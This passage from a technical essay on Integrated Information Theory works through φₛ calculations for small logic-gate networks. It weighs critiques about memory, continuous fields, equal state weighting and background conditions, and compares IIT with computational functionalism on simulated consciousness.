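In all the perfect circuits above, the effect has a probability of 1, so its differentiation is −log₂ 1 = 0. The mutual-copy pair's score drops from 2 ibits to 0. The three-gate network's score drops from 0.415 to 0, even though its cause, with a selectivity of 1/2, has a differentiation of 1 ibit. The partitions disrupt the circuits as much as before, but the score can't exceed the new limit.

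The two noisy logistic units A and B from the earlier table, with *k* = 4, score above zero under both formulas. When both are on, they stay on together with probability 0.81. The column for both units on sums to 1.32, so the chance level is 1.32 / 4 = 0.33. The effect ii is 0.81 × log₂(0.81 / 0.33) = 1.05 ibits. The cause's selectivity is 0.81 / 1.32 = 0.61, which gives a cause ii of about 0.80 ibits.

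If noise replaces the connection from A to B, B's chance of staying on falls from 0.90 to the average of 0.90 and 0.45, or 0.675. The base-2 logarithm of 0.90 / 0.675 is 0.415. Multiplying this by the cause's selectivity gives a loss of about a quarter of an ibit, which is smaller than the effect loss of 0.34. The opposite cut produces the same loss, and cutting both connections doubles it, so the ratios tie and the 2023 formula gives a φₛ of 0.51. Under the revision, the limit is −log₂ 0.81 = 0.30, and φₛ equals that limit.

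### Choosing among overlapping systems

IIT's postulate of exclusion requires a system to beat every candidate that shares units with it. IIT calls the winner a complex.

*Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* introduces the procedure with three noisy logistic units, again with *k* = 4. Unit *a* is off, while B and C are on (lowercase marks a unit that is off). Unit *a* alone scores 0.04 ibits, the pair *a*B scores 0.17, and all three together score 0.13. The pair has the highest score, so it is the complex, and C becomes part of the background. The triple is also integrated, but under IIT only the complex is conscious, so the triple has no consciousness of its own rather than slightly less than the pair.

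Why would adding a unit lower the score? Marshall and colleagues answer with three networks of four noisy units, all off. They express φₛ as a share of the network's intrinsic information:

- With strong connections running around the whole ring and weaker ones elsewhere, φₛ is 0.339, or 48.1% of the intrinsic information.
- With two closely linked pairs and weak connections between them, φₛ is 0.148, or 21.2%. The minimum partition separates the pairs in both directions.
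- With three closely linked units and a fourth that is weakly attached, φₛ is 0.063, or 10.0%. The minimum partition cuts only the fourth unit's outputs.

A weak spot of this kind, which Marshall and colleagues call a fault line, limits the score of everything that contains it. Dividing by N lets the calculation find fault lines between large groups. Without it, a partition that split a network in half would nearly always look worse than one that detached a single unit, merely because it cut more connections.

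The largest example has eight units. Five of them, A to E, form a ring with strong connections in one direction. F is strongly connected to itself, and G and H, which are noisier, are strongly connected to each other. Starting with A, adding B, C and then D raises intrinsic information each time, but φₛ stays low because an open chain always has a weak place to cut. Adding E closes the ring, and φₛ rises substantially. Adding any of the remaining three units creates another weak place to cut. The search first finds F, with 0.49 ibits, then the ring of five, with 0.12, and then G and H, with 0.06.

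When overlapping systems tie for the highest score, Marshall and colleagues count neither as definite. Both drop out, and the search continues among the remaining candidates. A tie between partitions, by contrast, gives a system a higher score.

The single unit F has a higher φₛ than a ring of five, but φₛ only determines which sets of units are complexes. IIT measures the amount of consciousness with another quantity, Φ, which adds up the integrated information of the causes and effects that the subsets of a complex specify, and of the overlaps between them. The two quantities can differ widely. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, a ring of six slightly noisy copying units is a complex with a φₛ of 1.74 ibits, yet its Φ is only 7.65. A network of six units with varied and overlapping connections is also a complex, and its Φ is 11,452.

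Calculating exact scores quickly becomes impractical as networks grow. The number of distinct partitions rises from 22 for three units to 510,313 for eight, and every subset needs its own search. Standard software can handle only about a dozen units. Mayeux (2026) avoids this limit in *Existence of an infinite family of substrates satisfying all the postulates* with a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that covers infinitely many network sizes. The networks are rings in which the number of units is at least eight and not a multiple of three. Each unit turns on if an odd number of units among itself and the next two are on.

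This rule extends XOR to three inputs. As with the two-input gate, noise in any input makes the output equally likely to be on or off, a loss of exactly 1 ibit. With all units on, a partition's score in ibits is therefore the number of units that have lost at least one input. Mayeux shows that every partition with the lowest ratio affects at least four units in this way, so the whole ring scores at least 4 ibits, while every smaller set of its units scores less than 4. This makes the whole ring a complex by the 2023 definitions, and the proof covers every state of the ring. Under the formula of Mayner and colleagues, the same rings score zero because they are perfectly deterministic.

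## Two rival views: no such table exists for real matter, or the computation is what counts

Every score in the gate examples was calculated from a complete table that somebody had written out. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* presents its postulates as applying in principle to any system of units in a state, which would include brains. One group of critics, several of whom have developed their own measures of integrated information, denies that most descriptions of real matter determine such a table. Computational functionalists think that even a complete table wouldn't settle whether a system is conscious, because what counts for them is the computation, and many different circuits can carry out the same one.

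### A system with memory

IIT's formulas assume that a process is Markovian, meaning that its present state alone determines the probabilities of its next state. Barrett and Mediano (2019) point out in *The Phi measure of integrated information is not well-defined for general physical systems* that many real processes are not Markovian.

A system with three states might go from a to b, from b to c, and from c back to a, one step per update. Its table has three rows, each with a single 1. If a researcher can't tell a from b and writes X for either and Y for c, the record repeats X, X, Y forever.

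The chance that Y follows X depends on the state before the present X. If that state was Y, the system is now in a and will go to b, so the chance is 0. If it was X, the system is now in b and will go to c, so the chance is 1. The researcher's table has only one row for X, so it can hold only one value for this chance. Intervening doesn't settle the value, because an experimenter can set the system to X only by setting it to a or to b. Always choosing a gives 0, always choosing b gives 1, and tossing a coin gives 1/2. Even a value of 1/2 describes a different system, because a quarter of visits to X would then last three updates or longer, whereas every real visit lasts exactly two.

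Coarse descriptions like X and Y matter because IIT has to compare every grain, meaning every choice of units, updates and states, to find the one with the highest score. Barrett and Mediano conclude that even one grain with memory leaves the result undefined. Such grains seem to be common in the brain. Barrett and Mediano cite studies that found memory in whole-head EEG recordings and in currents through membrane channels. Barrett and colleagues go further and say that the IIT algorithm produces no output for brains.

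Barrett and Mediano also objected in 2019 that IIT 3.0 compared probability distributions using a distance measure that its axioms didn't single out, and that other distances gave different results. This objection is much weaker now that IIT 4.0 has replaced that measure with the logarithmic formulas for intrinsic information. The memory problem remains because the new formulas start from the same kind of table.

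### Attempts to supply the missing number

If the memory covers only a finite number of steps, a standard remedy is to count the recent past as part of the present state, as *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) describes. In the example, a researcher would record the previous letter together with the present one. YX then leads to XX, XX to XY, and XY back to YX, so the next pair depends only on the present pair. But IIT requires setting a unit's state now, and nobody can set what a unit was doing one update ago. A researcher can set only the trace the past has left. Here that trace is the difference between a and b, so using the remedy means returning to the finer description.

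As another repair, Barrett and Mediano consider treating every possible past as equally likely and checking whether the answer converges as the past gets longer. But even in the three-state cycle, the system can produce only two of the 1,024 conceivable ten-letter sequences before a present X, so the other 1,022 have no next-state probabilities to average.

Their own counterexample is a random walk. A counter goes up or down by one at each update, with equal odds and no upper or lower limit, and a unit is on whenever the counter is above some threshold. If the counter is exactly one above the threshold, the unit stays on with probability 1/2. If it is any higher, the unit is certain to stay on. Averaging these cases requires a probability for each of infinitely many positions, and no probability distribution can make them all equally likely. Averaging equally over only the first *N* positions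 above the threshold gives a probability of 1 − 1/(2*N*) that the unit stays on. As *N* grows, this approaches 1, which would mean that the unit never switches off, even though the random walk crosses the threshold again and again.

This counterexample needs a counter without limits, which Tononi and Boly's assumption that the physical substrate is finite would exclude. With ten positions above the threshold, the unit's average chance of staying on is well defined, at 0.95. But the actual chance still depends on the unit's history. If the unit has only just switched on, the counter must be exactly one above the threshold, and the chance of staying on is 0.5. A finite substrate therefore ensures that the average exists, but the average may not describe what the unit does.

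Kleiner and Tull (2021), in *The Mathematical Structure of Integrated Information Theory*, replace the single next step with a trajectory. They impose a state on some of the units, give equal weight to every state of the others, and follow the probabilities over time. For continuous time, they favour the limit as time goes to infinity, if it exists. The three-state cycle has no such limit, since the chance of being in Y, starting from a, runs 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 without settling. In many noisy systems the limit exists but is the same for every starting state, so no state would count as having any effect.

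Barrett and colleagues object to an earlier step in this method. The IIT algorithm has to calculate how one part of a system evolves when the state of another part is unknown. Kleiner and Tull assign probabilities to the unknown part, but if the dynamics have memory, this doesn't determine how the first part evolves. The method assumes that each state has its own trajectory, but X doesn't, because a run that starts from X may continue with X, Y or with Y, X. Kleiner and Tull don't consider their definitions satisfactory as a general version of IIT. They offer them as evidence that the rest of the mathematics can still be used when the probabilities are obtained differently.

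IIT's own literature handles scale differently, which suggests a better reply. *Black-boxing and cause-effect power* (Marshall, Albantakis and Tononi, 2018) builds large elements out of small ones, over one or more of the small elements' updates. Someone who already has the fine table can calculate a coarse table from it instead of estimating one from a record of X's and Y's. If a and b are equally likely, the entry for Y after X is 1/2. If each coarse update lasts three steps, X always leads to X and Y to Y, so the memory disappears.

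This seems to answer the claim that coarse probabilities are undefined, as long as there is a finite, memoryless table at the smallest scale. It also makes the disputed number a matter of convention, since 1/2 depends on giving a and b equal weight. That convention can affect IIT's verdicts. Marshall and his co-authors found that a large-scale description can have more integrated information than a small-scale description of the same system, so IIT can't avoid the issue by always using the smallest units.

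### Fields instead of units

The reply works only if matter has a finite bottom level, and current physics doesn't describe one. Barrett and colleagues note that general relativity, Maxwell's electromagnetism and the standard model of particle physics all describe fields, which have a value at every point in space and change continuously over time. In these theories, even particles are waves in fields. Space and time might turn out to be discrete at the Planck scale, where quantum gravity becomes important, but IIT's proponents don't justify their discrete units that way. IIT therefore has a problem with both coarse and fine descriptions, because coarse ones tend to have memory and the finest ones physicists have don't contain discrete units.

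Barrett and colleagues would like a version of IIT that applies directly to fields. They favour the electromagnetic field, because its physics allows complicated configurations and the brain produces them. Neurons would still matter because they hold the field in shape. This version would not need to compare different grains. They also suggest that the formula might use only the field's present configuration, which would remove the memory problem.

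That would be a drastic change because it would eliminate the transition probability matrix. The critics reply that a system still needs complex causal mechanisms to reach complex configurations, so mechanisms would still matter indirectly. But two systems with different mechanisms could have the same configuration at one moment, and a formula that used only the configuration would give them the same score. A field theory could preserve IIT's distinction between inactive and disabled units only if disabling a unit changed the field. Nobody has yet produced the formula, and Barrett and colleagues are agnostic about whether anyone can.

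Discrete models can still be useful even though physicists use continuous fields. Meteorologists calculate the weather on a grid and expect the answers to converge as they refine it. IIT lacks a comparable result, and it is unclear whether its quantities even stay finite as the division into states gets finer. Kolmogorov-Sinai entropy, a measure of how unpredictable a system's behaviour is, offers an encouraging precedent. Mathematicians define it as the least upper bound over all ways of dividing up the states, and it is well defined for every ergodic system, roughly one whose long-run statistics don't depend on where it started. Barrett and Mediano suggest that IIT might build on it.

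### A score nobody has calculated for a real system

According to Barrett and colleagues, no one has computed φₛ for a real physical system or even a realistic model of one. The published calculations are for small sets of two-state units that update together and have no memory or internal parts. A real neuron can be divided repeatedly, down to individual particles. Researchers would have to compare all these divisions, every update length and every way of defining the states, and nobody has worked out how.

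This objection is weaker than the one about memory. Barrett and Mediano acknowledge that a physical system might have a definite maximum that no outside observer could ever compute. Many physical quantities are impractical to calculate exactly. The gap is more serious here because researchers can't approximate a quantity unless it is well defined, and can't judge the approximation without some bound on the error. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's for a rocket's path, and physicists can calculate how much the two answers will differ. Gross domestic product, by contrast, is only a proxy for living standards, because no formula connects them.

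Barrett and colleagues put the perturbational complexity index in the second category. Some simulations with logic gates have related it to an earlier version of Φ, but there is no such link for a realistic model of a whole brain. Other proxies for Φ vary widely even in simple simulated systems, and changing one parameter can raise one proxy while lowering another. The index's success in patients therefore supports the general idea that consciousness involves integration and diversity, but gives little support to the particular formulas in the previous section. It is also compatible with other theories.

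Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's mathematical structures, from a weak version, in which researchers look for measures of brain dynamics that help explain features of experience. They don't conclude that researchers should abandon IIT. The weak version doesn't need a universal table, and some of the strong version's results don't depend on calculating Φ. For example, IIT's account of why visual space feels extended uses a grid of units and depends only on which groups of units can be separated without cutting a connection.

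### The case for computation

Computational functionalists instead reject the claim, made by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch, that a digital simulation of a human brain, accurate down to the neurons and synapses, would experience nothing. Their objection would remain even if every object had a perfect table.

Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, tests this claim with a thought experiment, popularised by the philosopher David Chalmers, in which tiny robots replace a person's neurons one at a time. In Shanahan's version, each robot passes its neuron's incoming signals to an outside computer, which simulates the neuron and sends back the output. Once two connected neurons are both simulated, the connection between them is simulated too, so the physical feedback loops that IIT relies on gradually disappear. The person's behaviour stays the same,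 but their consciousness must vanish suddenly, fade, or persist. Functionalism implies that it persists, while Shanahan thinks Tononi and Koch are committed to saying that it fades.

He then imagines that the patient is Tononi, who doesn't know about the procedure. This "Twin Tononi" keeps defending IIT and insisting that he is conscious. When someone shows him a scan of his head, he can reject the evidence, deny that he is conscious, or give up his objection to functionalism. Shanahan thinks he would give up the objection, because the real Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he can't doubt, and his twin has functionally equivalent processes that lead to the same statements.

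Shanahan also asks whether the real Tononi would accept $10,000 to be tortured while in simulated form, with the memory erased before his biological neurons took over again. If IIT is right, the simulated Tononi would feel nothing, so he would have no reason to refuse, yet Shanahan doubts that anyone would accept. This part of the argument is less persuasive, because a person who was 95% sure of IIT would still have good reason to refuse $10,000 for a 5% chance of real torture.

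The argument about self-knowledge is harder to answer. Shanahan points out that a high Φ plays no part in producing a person's claim to be conscious, since nobody makes that claim after scanning their own brain and calculating a score. He contrasts this with an imagined machine that does calculate its own Φ, and therefore reports correctly that it is conscious according to IIT. A copy with low Φ would calculate a low value and report that it wasn't. But Tononi and his twin make the same claim for the same functional reasons, so it is hard to see why only one of them is entitled to it.

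A defender of IIT could answer that people know their experience by having it, whatever processes produce their words. On that view, Tononi knows something his twin doesn't, even though they say the same things. This is consistent, but it means that people would say the same things about their experience whether or not IIT's verdict was correct. That is awkward for a theory whose axioms come from researchers reflecting on experience and writing down what they found. Shanahan thinks a modified measure of integrated information might help identify the functional organisation that leads people to regard something as conscious. He isn't trying to establish functionalism or reject IIT outright.

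### Which computation is a system really performing?

Functionalism also has a difficulty, because "the same computation" may be too easy a condition to meet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that almost any object performs almost any computation, given a sufficiently contrived code for translating physical states into computational ones. By that argument, even a rock could count as running the program of a human mind.

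Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, respond by restricting which computations count. The states must be distinctions that affect how the system itself behaves when someone intervenes on it. Any comparison between two systems must include interventions on their internal parts, because matching outputs aren't enough.

Kanai and Ma illustrate this with two variables, *x* and *y*. At each update, *x* takes *y*'s old value, while *y* becomes the XOR of *x*'s old value and an input. The output is *x*. One machine implements the rule with two registers that are overwritten at each step. Another has a separate pair of components for every time step, with signals running only forwards. Suppose everything starts at 0 and the inputs stay at 0. Holding the first machine's *y* register at 1 makes the output 1 at every later step. Fixing the second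 machine's first *y* component at 1 makes the output 1 at the next step and 0 at the one after. An experimenter would have to fix a series of components to reproduce the effect of holding one register. Kanai and Ma therefore count the machines as different, though their outputs agree for every sequence of inputs up to the length for which the second machine was built.

This brings functionalism closer to IIT, since both views now depend on interventions and both can distinguish a feedback circuit from a forward-only copy. They still differ over the units. IIT's analyses of computers start from hardware elements, but Kanai and Ma argue that choosing those elements is itself an outsider's decision. They allow a unit to be a combination of hardware variables if that better describes how the system's own states behave.

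Their definition also deals with the X and Y example, because it requires that the present group of states, together with any input and intervention, determine the next group. X fails this test because a leads to X and b leads to Y, so they never have to fill in the ambiguous row. IIT could adopt a similar rule and skip every grain with memory, which would answer the argument that one bad grain invalidates the maximum. But its proponents would need to justify the rule from their axioms, and it might exclude most of the scales at which neuroscientists describe brains.

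Kanai and Ma's view shares some of the problems they identify in other views. Their formal framework covers only finite, deterministic systems in discrete time, so it is no better suited to continuous fields than IIT is. They also have no rule for choosing among several acceptable grains, whereas IIT does. Their main theorem is that if consciousness depends on this kind of organisation, any system that realises the organisation has the same consciousness-relevant properties. As they acknowledge, this follows almost immediately from the definitions. It doesn't show that consciousness depends on such organisation, or that any existing computer is organised this way.

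### Where the three views part

| Disputed point | IIT | Barrett and colleagues | Kanai and Ma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the present state fix the next-state probabilities? | Yes, in a complete model of the smallest units | Not at every grain, and IIT has to compare them all | Only groupings of states that pass this test count |
| How much weight does each possible state get? | The same for all | Equal weights don't exist for some unbounded quantities | None, because systems must match state by state |
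| What is the system made of? | Discrete units, at the grain with the highest score | Probably continuous fields | Any states that the system's own dynamics distinguish |
| Can several grains be conscious at once? | No | A field theory might not need grains | Possibly |
| Could a simulated brain be conscious? | Not on a conventional digital computer, according to Tononi and Koch | Under their field proposal, it would depend on the computer's physical field | Yes, if it realises the right organisation |

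The last two rows are closely connected. Suppose a computer simulates a brain, and small groups of its hardware elements each have more integrated information than the simulated brain as a whole. Under IIT's exclusion postulate, the small groups have experience and the larger organisation has none of its own. Without exclusion, the simulated brain could be conscious as well as the hardware. Kanai and Ma don't claim that exclusion is false, but they accept that the possibility of simulated consciousness depends on whether it is. Barrett and colleagues consider exclusion a reasonable assumption, but arguably the only IIT axiom that isn't obvious from introspection.

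## Should every state count equally?

When IIT averages over several states, it weights them equally. Each of the eight states of the three-gate network therefore counts for one eighth, even if the network never enters that state when left alone. The transition probability matrix doesn't determine these weights.

Equal weights enter the formulas for intrinsic information in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* at three points. Two are the chance levels, p(*e*) for effects and p(*s*) for causes, which are plain averages over all the states the system could start from. The other is Bayes' rule, which requires a prior probability for every possible earlier state *c*. With three gates, IIT sets each one to 1/8:

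p(*c* | *s*) = p(*s* | *c*) × (1/8) / p(*s*) = p(*s* | *c*) / (sum of the column for *s*)

The eighths cancel, so the prior is easy to overlook in the final expression. The noise that replaces cut connections is uniform too.

### What an observer of the three gates would find

If the three-gate network starts in 000, it stays there. From any other state, it reaches the cycle between 100 and 001 within four updates. An observer of that cycle never sees B switch on and finds the network in each of the two states half the time. Each state determines the next, so knowing the present state removes 1 bit of uncertainty about the next one.

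The figure is higher if an experimenter sets the network to each of its eight states equally often. The next state is then 100 in two of the eight cases, 101 in two, and 000, 001, 110 and 111 in one each. The uncertainty about the next state is therefore 2 × (1/4 × 2) + 4 × (1/8 × 3) = 2.5 bits. Knowing the present state removes all of this uncertainty because the gates are deterministic.

The two methods also identify causes differently. In the observed cycle, 100 always follows 001. IIT treats 001 and 110 as equal candidates for the cause of 100, because either would lead to it, even though 110 never occurs in the cycle.

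| | All eight states weighted equally | Frequencies in the observed cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Average information about the next state | 2.5 bits | 1 bit |
| Effect ii of 100 | 3 ibits | 1 ibit |
| Cause ii of 100 | 1 ibit | 1 ibit |
| Probability that 100 came from 110 | 1/2 | 0 |
| φₛ in state 100 (2023 formula) | 0.415 ibits | 0 |

φₛ is zero because the calculation also uses the observed frequencies for the noise in the partitions. Cutting B's outputs then replaces B's signal with one that is always off, which changes nothing because B is always off in the cycle. With these frequencies, the calculation gives the same result for a working AND gate that happens to be off as for a broken one, and IIT's proponents insist on distinguishing the two.

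Using the observed frequencies only in Bayes' rule instead raises φₛ from 0.415 to 0.83 ibits, because the state 001 becomes the certain cause of 100 and every cause loss doubles. The choice of weights can therefore raise, lower or remove a score, depending on where the weights are applied.

The contrast is even greater for a network that stays in 000. An observer finds no information because nothing ever changes. With equal weights, however, 000 specifies both its cause and its effect with 3 ibits, and φₛ is again 0.415. Balduzzi and Tononi accepted this kind of result in 2008, when they found that some networks integrate a little information even during long periods of inactivity, because staying inactive still rules out alternative earlier states.

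### Why intervene, and why equally?

IIT weights states equally partly because it requires that a system's existence not depend on an observer. Albantakis and colleagues infer in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* that information should be relative to all the states in the system's table, weighted equally, rather than to a recorded distribution. Recorded frequencies depend on when the recording started and ended. If two identical three-gate networks are both in state 100, but one started there and the other started in 010 and passed through 101, 111 and 110, their records differ, and a measure based on them could give the networks different scores. IIT's score depends only on the table and the present state, which are the same for both.

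Balduzzi and Tononi similarly argue that a system generates information only by passing a state through its mechanisms, so before that happens, "no perturbation can be ruled out". They describe the uniform distribution as a formal expression of complete ignorance.

Counting every state equally also avoids confounding, as when a household's habit makes the radio seem to heat the kettle. Mayner and colleagues explain in their paper on the PyPhi software that IIT imposes this uniformity to separate the direct causal relationships across one update from the influence of earlier states.

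A's next state depends only on B and C, but in the observed cycle A seems to switch itself, coming on whenever it was off and going off whenever it was on. This pattern arises because C is on exactly when A is off in the cycle. If an experimenter sets the system to each of its eight states equally often, the correlation between A and C disappears. A then comes on in three cases out of four whether it was previously on or off, which correctly shows that A has no effect on itself.

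But this argument doesn't justify IIT's equal weighting of states, because unequal weights can isolate direct causes just as well. To remove the confounding, the experimenter only has to set the units independently of one another and of the past. If they turned each unit on with a probability of 0.1 instead of 0.5, A would come on with a probability of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, again regardless of its own previous state.

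The case for *equal* weights has to rest on the argument about observers. Once the list of states is fixed, equal weighting is the only rule that gives the same weights however someone renames the states. Any other rule favours some states, and IIT's proponents can reasonably ask what in the system would justify that. A critic could answer that the system's long-run behaviour would, since it is as independent of an observer as the table is and, for many noisy systems, follows from the table alone.

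### Measures of what a system actually does

Researchers who work with brain recordings usually have no table of transition probabilities, so they have developed measures that use the observed distribution of states instead of a uniform one. *Measuring Integrated Information* (2018) compares six of these measures and explains that they describe a system's dynamics rather than its mechanisms. They quantify what the preceding states were likely to have been, given how the system behaves, whereas IIT's measures concern which states could have caused the present one. The measures based on observed distributions also work for continuous quantities such as voltages, for which a uniform distribution may not exist.

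In *Measuring integrated information from the decoding perspective*, Oizumi, Amari and colleagues (2015) developed a measure called Φ* for observed data and proved that it equals the original Φ if all past states are assumed to be equally likely. The two measures therefore differ only in the distribution of past states they use.

Tegmark goes further in *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* and argues that the uniform distribution is inappropriate for most physical systems. In a brain, it would mean that typical neurons fire about half the time, which is more extreme than an epileptic seizure. For partitions, he describes an alternative called "mild noising", in which the noise matches the observed frequencies of each part's states. The zero for the observed cycle above comes from this kind of noise.

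Suppose that each neuron in a group of 100 is on in 5% of updates, so that about five are on at a time. If all 2¹⁰⁰ joint states count equally, the states with ten or fewer neurons on have a combined weight of less than one in ten quadrillion. An average over the whole table would then depend almost entirely on states that the brain never enters, and for those states, researchers must rely entirely on the model's rules. A small error in how the rules handle extreme activity could therefore matter more than a large error about normal activity. This doesn't refute IIT, which is explicitly about what a system could do.

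Observed distributions can be hard to estimate, because the brain's statistics may change during a long recording and a short one may miss some states the brain could enter. They also leave open which formula to use. *Measuring Integrated Information* tested the six measures on simulated systems in which each variable is a weighted sum of every variable's previous value, plus noise. With two variables, as their noise became more similar, one measure fell below zero, another grew without limit, a third didn't change, and the other three fell to zero. Among six networks of eight variables, all six measures ranked the fully connected network last, and most ranked a one-way ring first.

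Marshall, Gomez-Ramirez and Tononi (2016), in *Integrated Information and State Differentiation*, look for a practical substitute that stays closer to intervention. They set a system to each of its possible states and count how many different states it can enter after one update. The three-gate network can enter six of its eight states. In a deterministic system, if no state leads to a given state, some other state must have an extra cause. In this network, no state leads to 010 or 011, and 100 and 101 have two causes each. Extra causes make the past less certain and lower the cause information.

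In simulations of small artificial networks that had evolved integrated structures, Φ rose roughly linearly with measures of this kind. The researchers also estimated Φ from a network's responses to varied sensory inputs, without setting its internal units directly. This method works only if the system is already known to be integrated and well connected to its environment, so it can't replace the test for integration.

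### Settings that nobody can produce

Equal weighting assumes that someone could, at least in principle, set the units to every combination of states. The states 010 and 011 of the three gates are consistent with this assumption, because an experimenter can set the gates to them even though no state leads to either.

Other combinations may be physically impossible. A model of a seesaw might treat the left end and the right end as separate units, each either up or down. Two of the four joint states are impossible as long as the plank stays rigid. No experiment can fill in those rows of the transition probability matrix, so an average that weights every state equally can't be computed. Under IIT's definition of a unit, the seesaw should count as one unit because nobody can set its two ends separately.

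That answer is harder to give when the units are separate devices and only some combinations are impossible. Suppose a power supply fault in the three-gate network means that B can be on only while A is on. This rules out 010 and 011. The other six states still lead only to one another, so the network behaves normally in every state it can enter. Weighting those six states equally would raise the chance level of 001 from 1/8 to 1/6 and lower the effect ii of 100 from 3 to 2.58 ibits.

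Weighting the six states equally also brings back the confounding. When A is off, the only permitted states are 000 and 001, and A turns on next in one of them. When A is on, it stays on in three of the four permitted states. The probability that A will be on next is therefore 1/2 if A is off and 3/4 if it is on, so A seems to affect its own next state even though it has no connection to itself. This happens because B is never on unless A is.

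In this case, equal weights and independent settings are incompatible, although IIT normally gets both from the same distribution. A researcher could still ignore the fault and calculate all eight rows from the gates' rules. That would preserve IIT's method, but two of the rows would describe experiments that nobody could carry out on the real device. Since IIT defines the physical in terms of what an observer can manipulate and observe, its proponents would need to explain why those rows should count.

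### When one state becomes two

Equal weights also depend on how a researcher divides up the states. If a unit is either off or on, each state has a weight of 1/2. If the researcher distinguishes two levels of "on", dim and bright, each of the three states has a weight of 1/3, and the total weight of being on rises to 2/3. This is a familiar problem for the principle of indifference, the philosophical rule that possibilities should have equal probabilities if there is no reason to favour any of them.

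Suppose a gate B copies A, coming on whether A is dim or bright. Counting dim and bright as separate states changes the scores, even though B behaves exactly as before. With two states for A, replacing the connection with noise gives B a probability of 1/2 of being on. If A is on, B would otherwise certainly have come on, so the loss is log₂ 2 = 1 ibit. With three states for A, the probability under noise is 2/3, and the loss drops to log₂ (3/2) = 0.585 ibits. If A is off, B would otherwise certainly have gone off, and the loss rises from 1 ibit with two states to log₂ 3 = 1.585 ibits with three. With 1,023 levels of "on", the loss when A is off would be 10 ibits.

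B responds the same way to dim and bright, so one could argue that the distinction makes no difference within the system and the model should leave it out. This argument fits IIT's view of existence well. However, IIT chooses the grain with the highest φₛ, and that rule doesn't obviously exclude useless distinctions. When A is off, including this one increases the loss.

Current IIT avoids this example by allowing only two states per unit. The researcher would have to describe A with two units, one for off or on and another for dim or bright. That gives four joint states, two of them on, so the weight of being on is 1/2 again. But this description requires "off and dim" and "off and bright" to be different states of the device. If they aren't, one of the four settings is impossible, which is the same problem as with the faulty power supply.

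Balduzzi and Tononi give an example in which whether a system is integrated depends on how it is described. Two components each have 2ⁿ possible outputs, and one copies the other. Treated as two units, they integrate *n* bits. But if each component consists of *n* separate two-state elements, and each element interacts only with its counterpart, the system is a set of *n* independent pairs. Each pair integrates 1 bit, and the system as a whole integrates none. Balduzzi and Tononi conclude that the analysis has to start from elementary components. This removes the ambiguity if elementary components exist and have a natural list of states, but physics doesn't clearly support that assumption.

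### Equal weights for paths

*Information as Maximum-Caliber Deviation* (Kearney, 2026) derives part of IIT's method from maximum caliber, a principle physicists use to make inferences about systems that change over time. A path here is a present state and the next state, and caliber is the entropy of the distribution over paths. Under this principle, one chooses the distribution with the highest caliber that the system's dynamics allow, which assumes as little as possible beyond those dynamics. Kearney defines information as the amount by which a system's path entropy falls short of this maximum.

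The entropy of the paths has two parts:

path entropy = entropy of the present state + average entropy of the next state, given the present one

In a deterministic system, the second part is always zero, so the path entropy is highest when the present state is most uncertain, meaning all states are equally likely. For the three-gate network, the maximum is 3 bits. Kearney uses this to show that the uniform distributions in IIT 3.0, which he treats as a theory of deterministic systems, follow from maximum caliber.

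In a noisy system, the second part can favour some states over others. If *h*(*x*) is the entropy of the next state after *x*, measured with natural logarithms, the weight of *x* is:

weight of *x* = e^(*h*(*x*)) / (sum of e^(*h*) over all states)

Suppose a unit always stays off once it is off, but is equally likely to stay on or turn off when it is on. Then *h* is 0 for off and ln 2 for on, and the weights are 1/3 and 2/3. The three possible paths (off to off, on to on, and on to off) each have a probability of 1/3. Equal weights for the two states would give the paths probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and a path entropy of 1.5 bits instead of the maximum of 1.585.

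The two logistic units from the earlier examples show the same effect. Their next states are fairly predictable when both are on or both are off, but when they differ, each has a nearly even chance of being on next. Maximum caliber gives a weight of about 0.16 to each state in which the units agree and about 0.34 to each state in which they differ, whereas IIT gives each of the four states 0.25.

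The derivation therefore supports weighting states equally only if every state leaves the same amount of uncertainty about the next state. Deterministic circuits meet this condition, as do gates whose error rate is the same for all inputs. The logistic units don't, but IIT 4.0 still weights their states equally. So the derivation gives the theory only limited support, especially since the 2025 revision of the formula gives every deterministic system a φₛ of zero.

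Kearney describes the version for noisy systems as inspired by IIT, not a restatement of it. This version locates information in the movement between states, whereas IIT locates it in the cause-effect power of the system's current state. Its exact relationship to Φ remains unproven. A defender of IIT could also point out that an experimenter can set a system's present state but not its path, because the system produces the next state. That is a good reason to assign weights to states and derive the paths from the table, but it doesn't show that the weights must be equal.

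## What happens to everything outside the system

To find out whether the three gates form a complex, we still have to score every pair and every single gate, each of which leaves out at least one gate. The units outside a candidate system are its background units, and Grasso and colleagues call their current state the background conditions. They think the background conditions in the human brain probably include the level of activity below the cortex, the supply of oxygenated blood, and the state of the thalamic cells that relay signals from the senses.

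Without a rule for the background, a pair of gates has no transition probability matrix, because the pair's own state doesn't determine what happens next. For example, the AND gate B is the background for the pair made up of the OR gate A and the XOR gate C. When A is on and C is off, the pair's state, written in the order AC, is 10. The next state is 01 if B is off and 10 if B is on.

IIT's postulate of intrinsicality, which requires a system to have causes and effects within itself, is also a reason to neutralise the background. If B switched A and C on at the same time, a table that ignored B would show A and C changing together, and the analysis would attribute to the pair a pattern that B produced.

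### From one pinned table to two

IIT 3.0 fixed, or "pinned", all outside units in their current state throughout the analysis. The January 2023 preprint of *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* did the same and called the operation causal conditioning. As before, *s*, *e* and *c* are the system's present, next and earlier states, and *w* is the present state of the background. The preprint used one table in both directions:

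effects: p(*e* | *s*) = p(*e* | *s*, *w*)

causes: p(*s* | *c*) = p(*s* | *c*, *w*)

Pinning the background to its present state makes sense for effects, because that state influences the next update. For causes, the relevant state is the background's state one update earlier, which may have been different.

For the three-gate network in state 101, pinning gives a cause that can't have produced the present state. Only 010 and 011 lead to 101, so B must have been on one update earlier. The preprint's rule nevertheless calculates the causes as if B had been off then, because it is off now. With B off, A and C copy each other, so the only possible cause of their present state, 11, is 11. But if A and C had been on with B off, the network would have been in 101, which leads to 111 rather than 101. The same problem would arise for a chip's clock line that alternates at every update, since its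 previous state is always the opposite of its present one.

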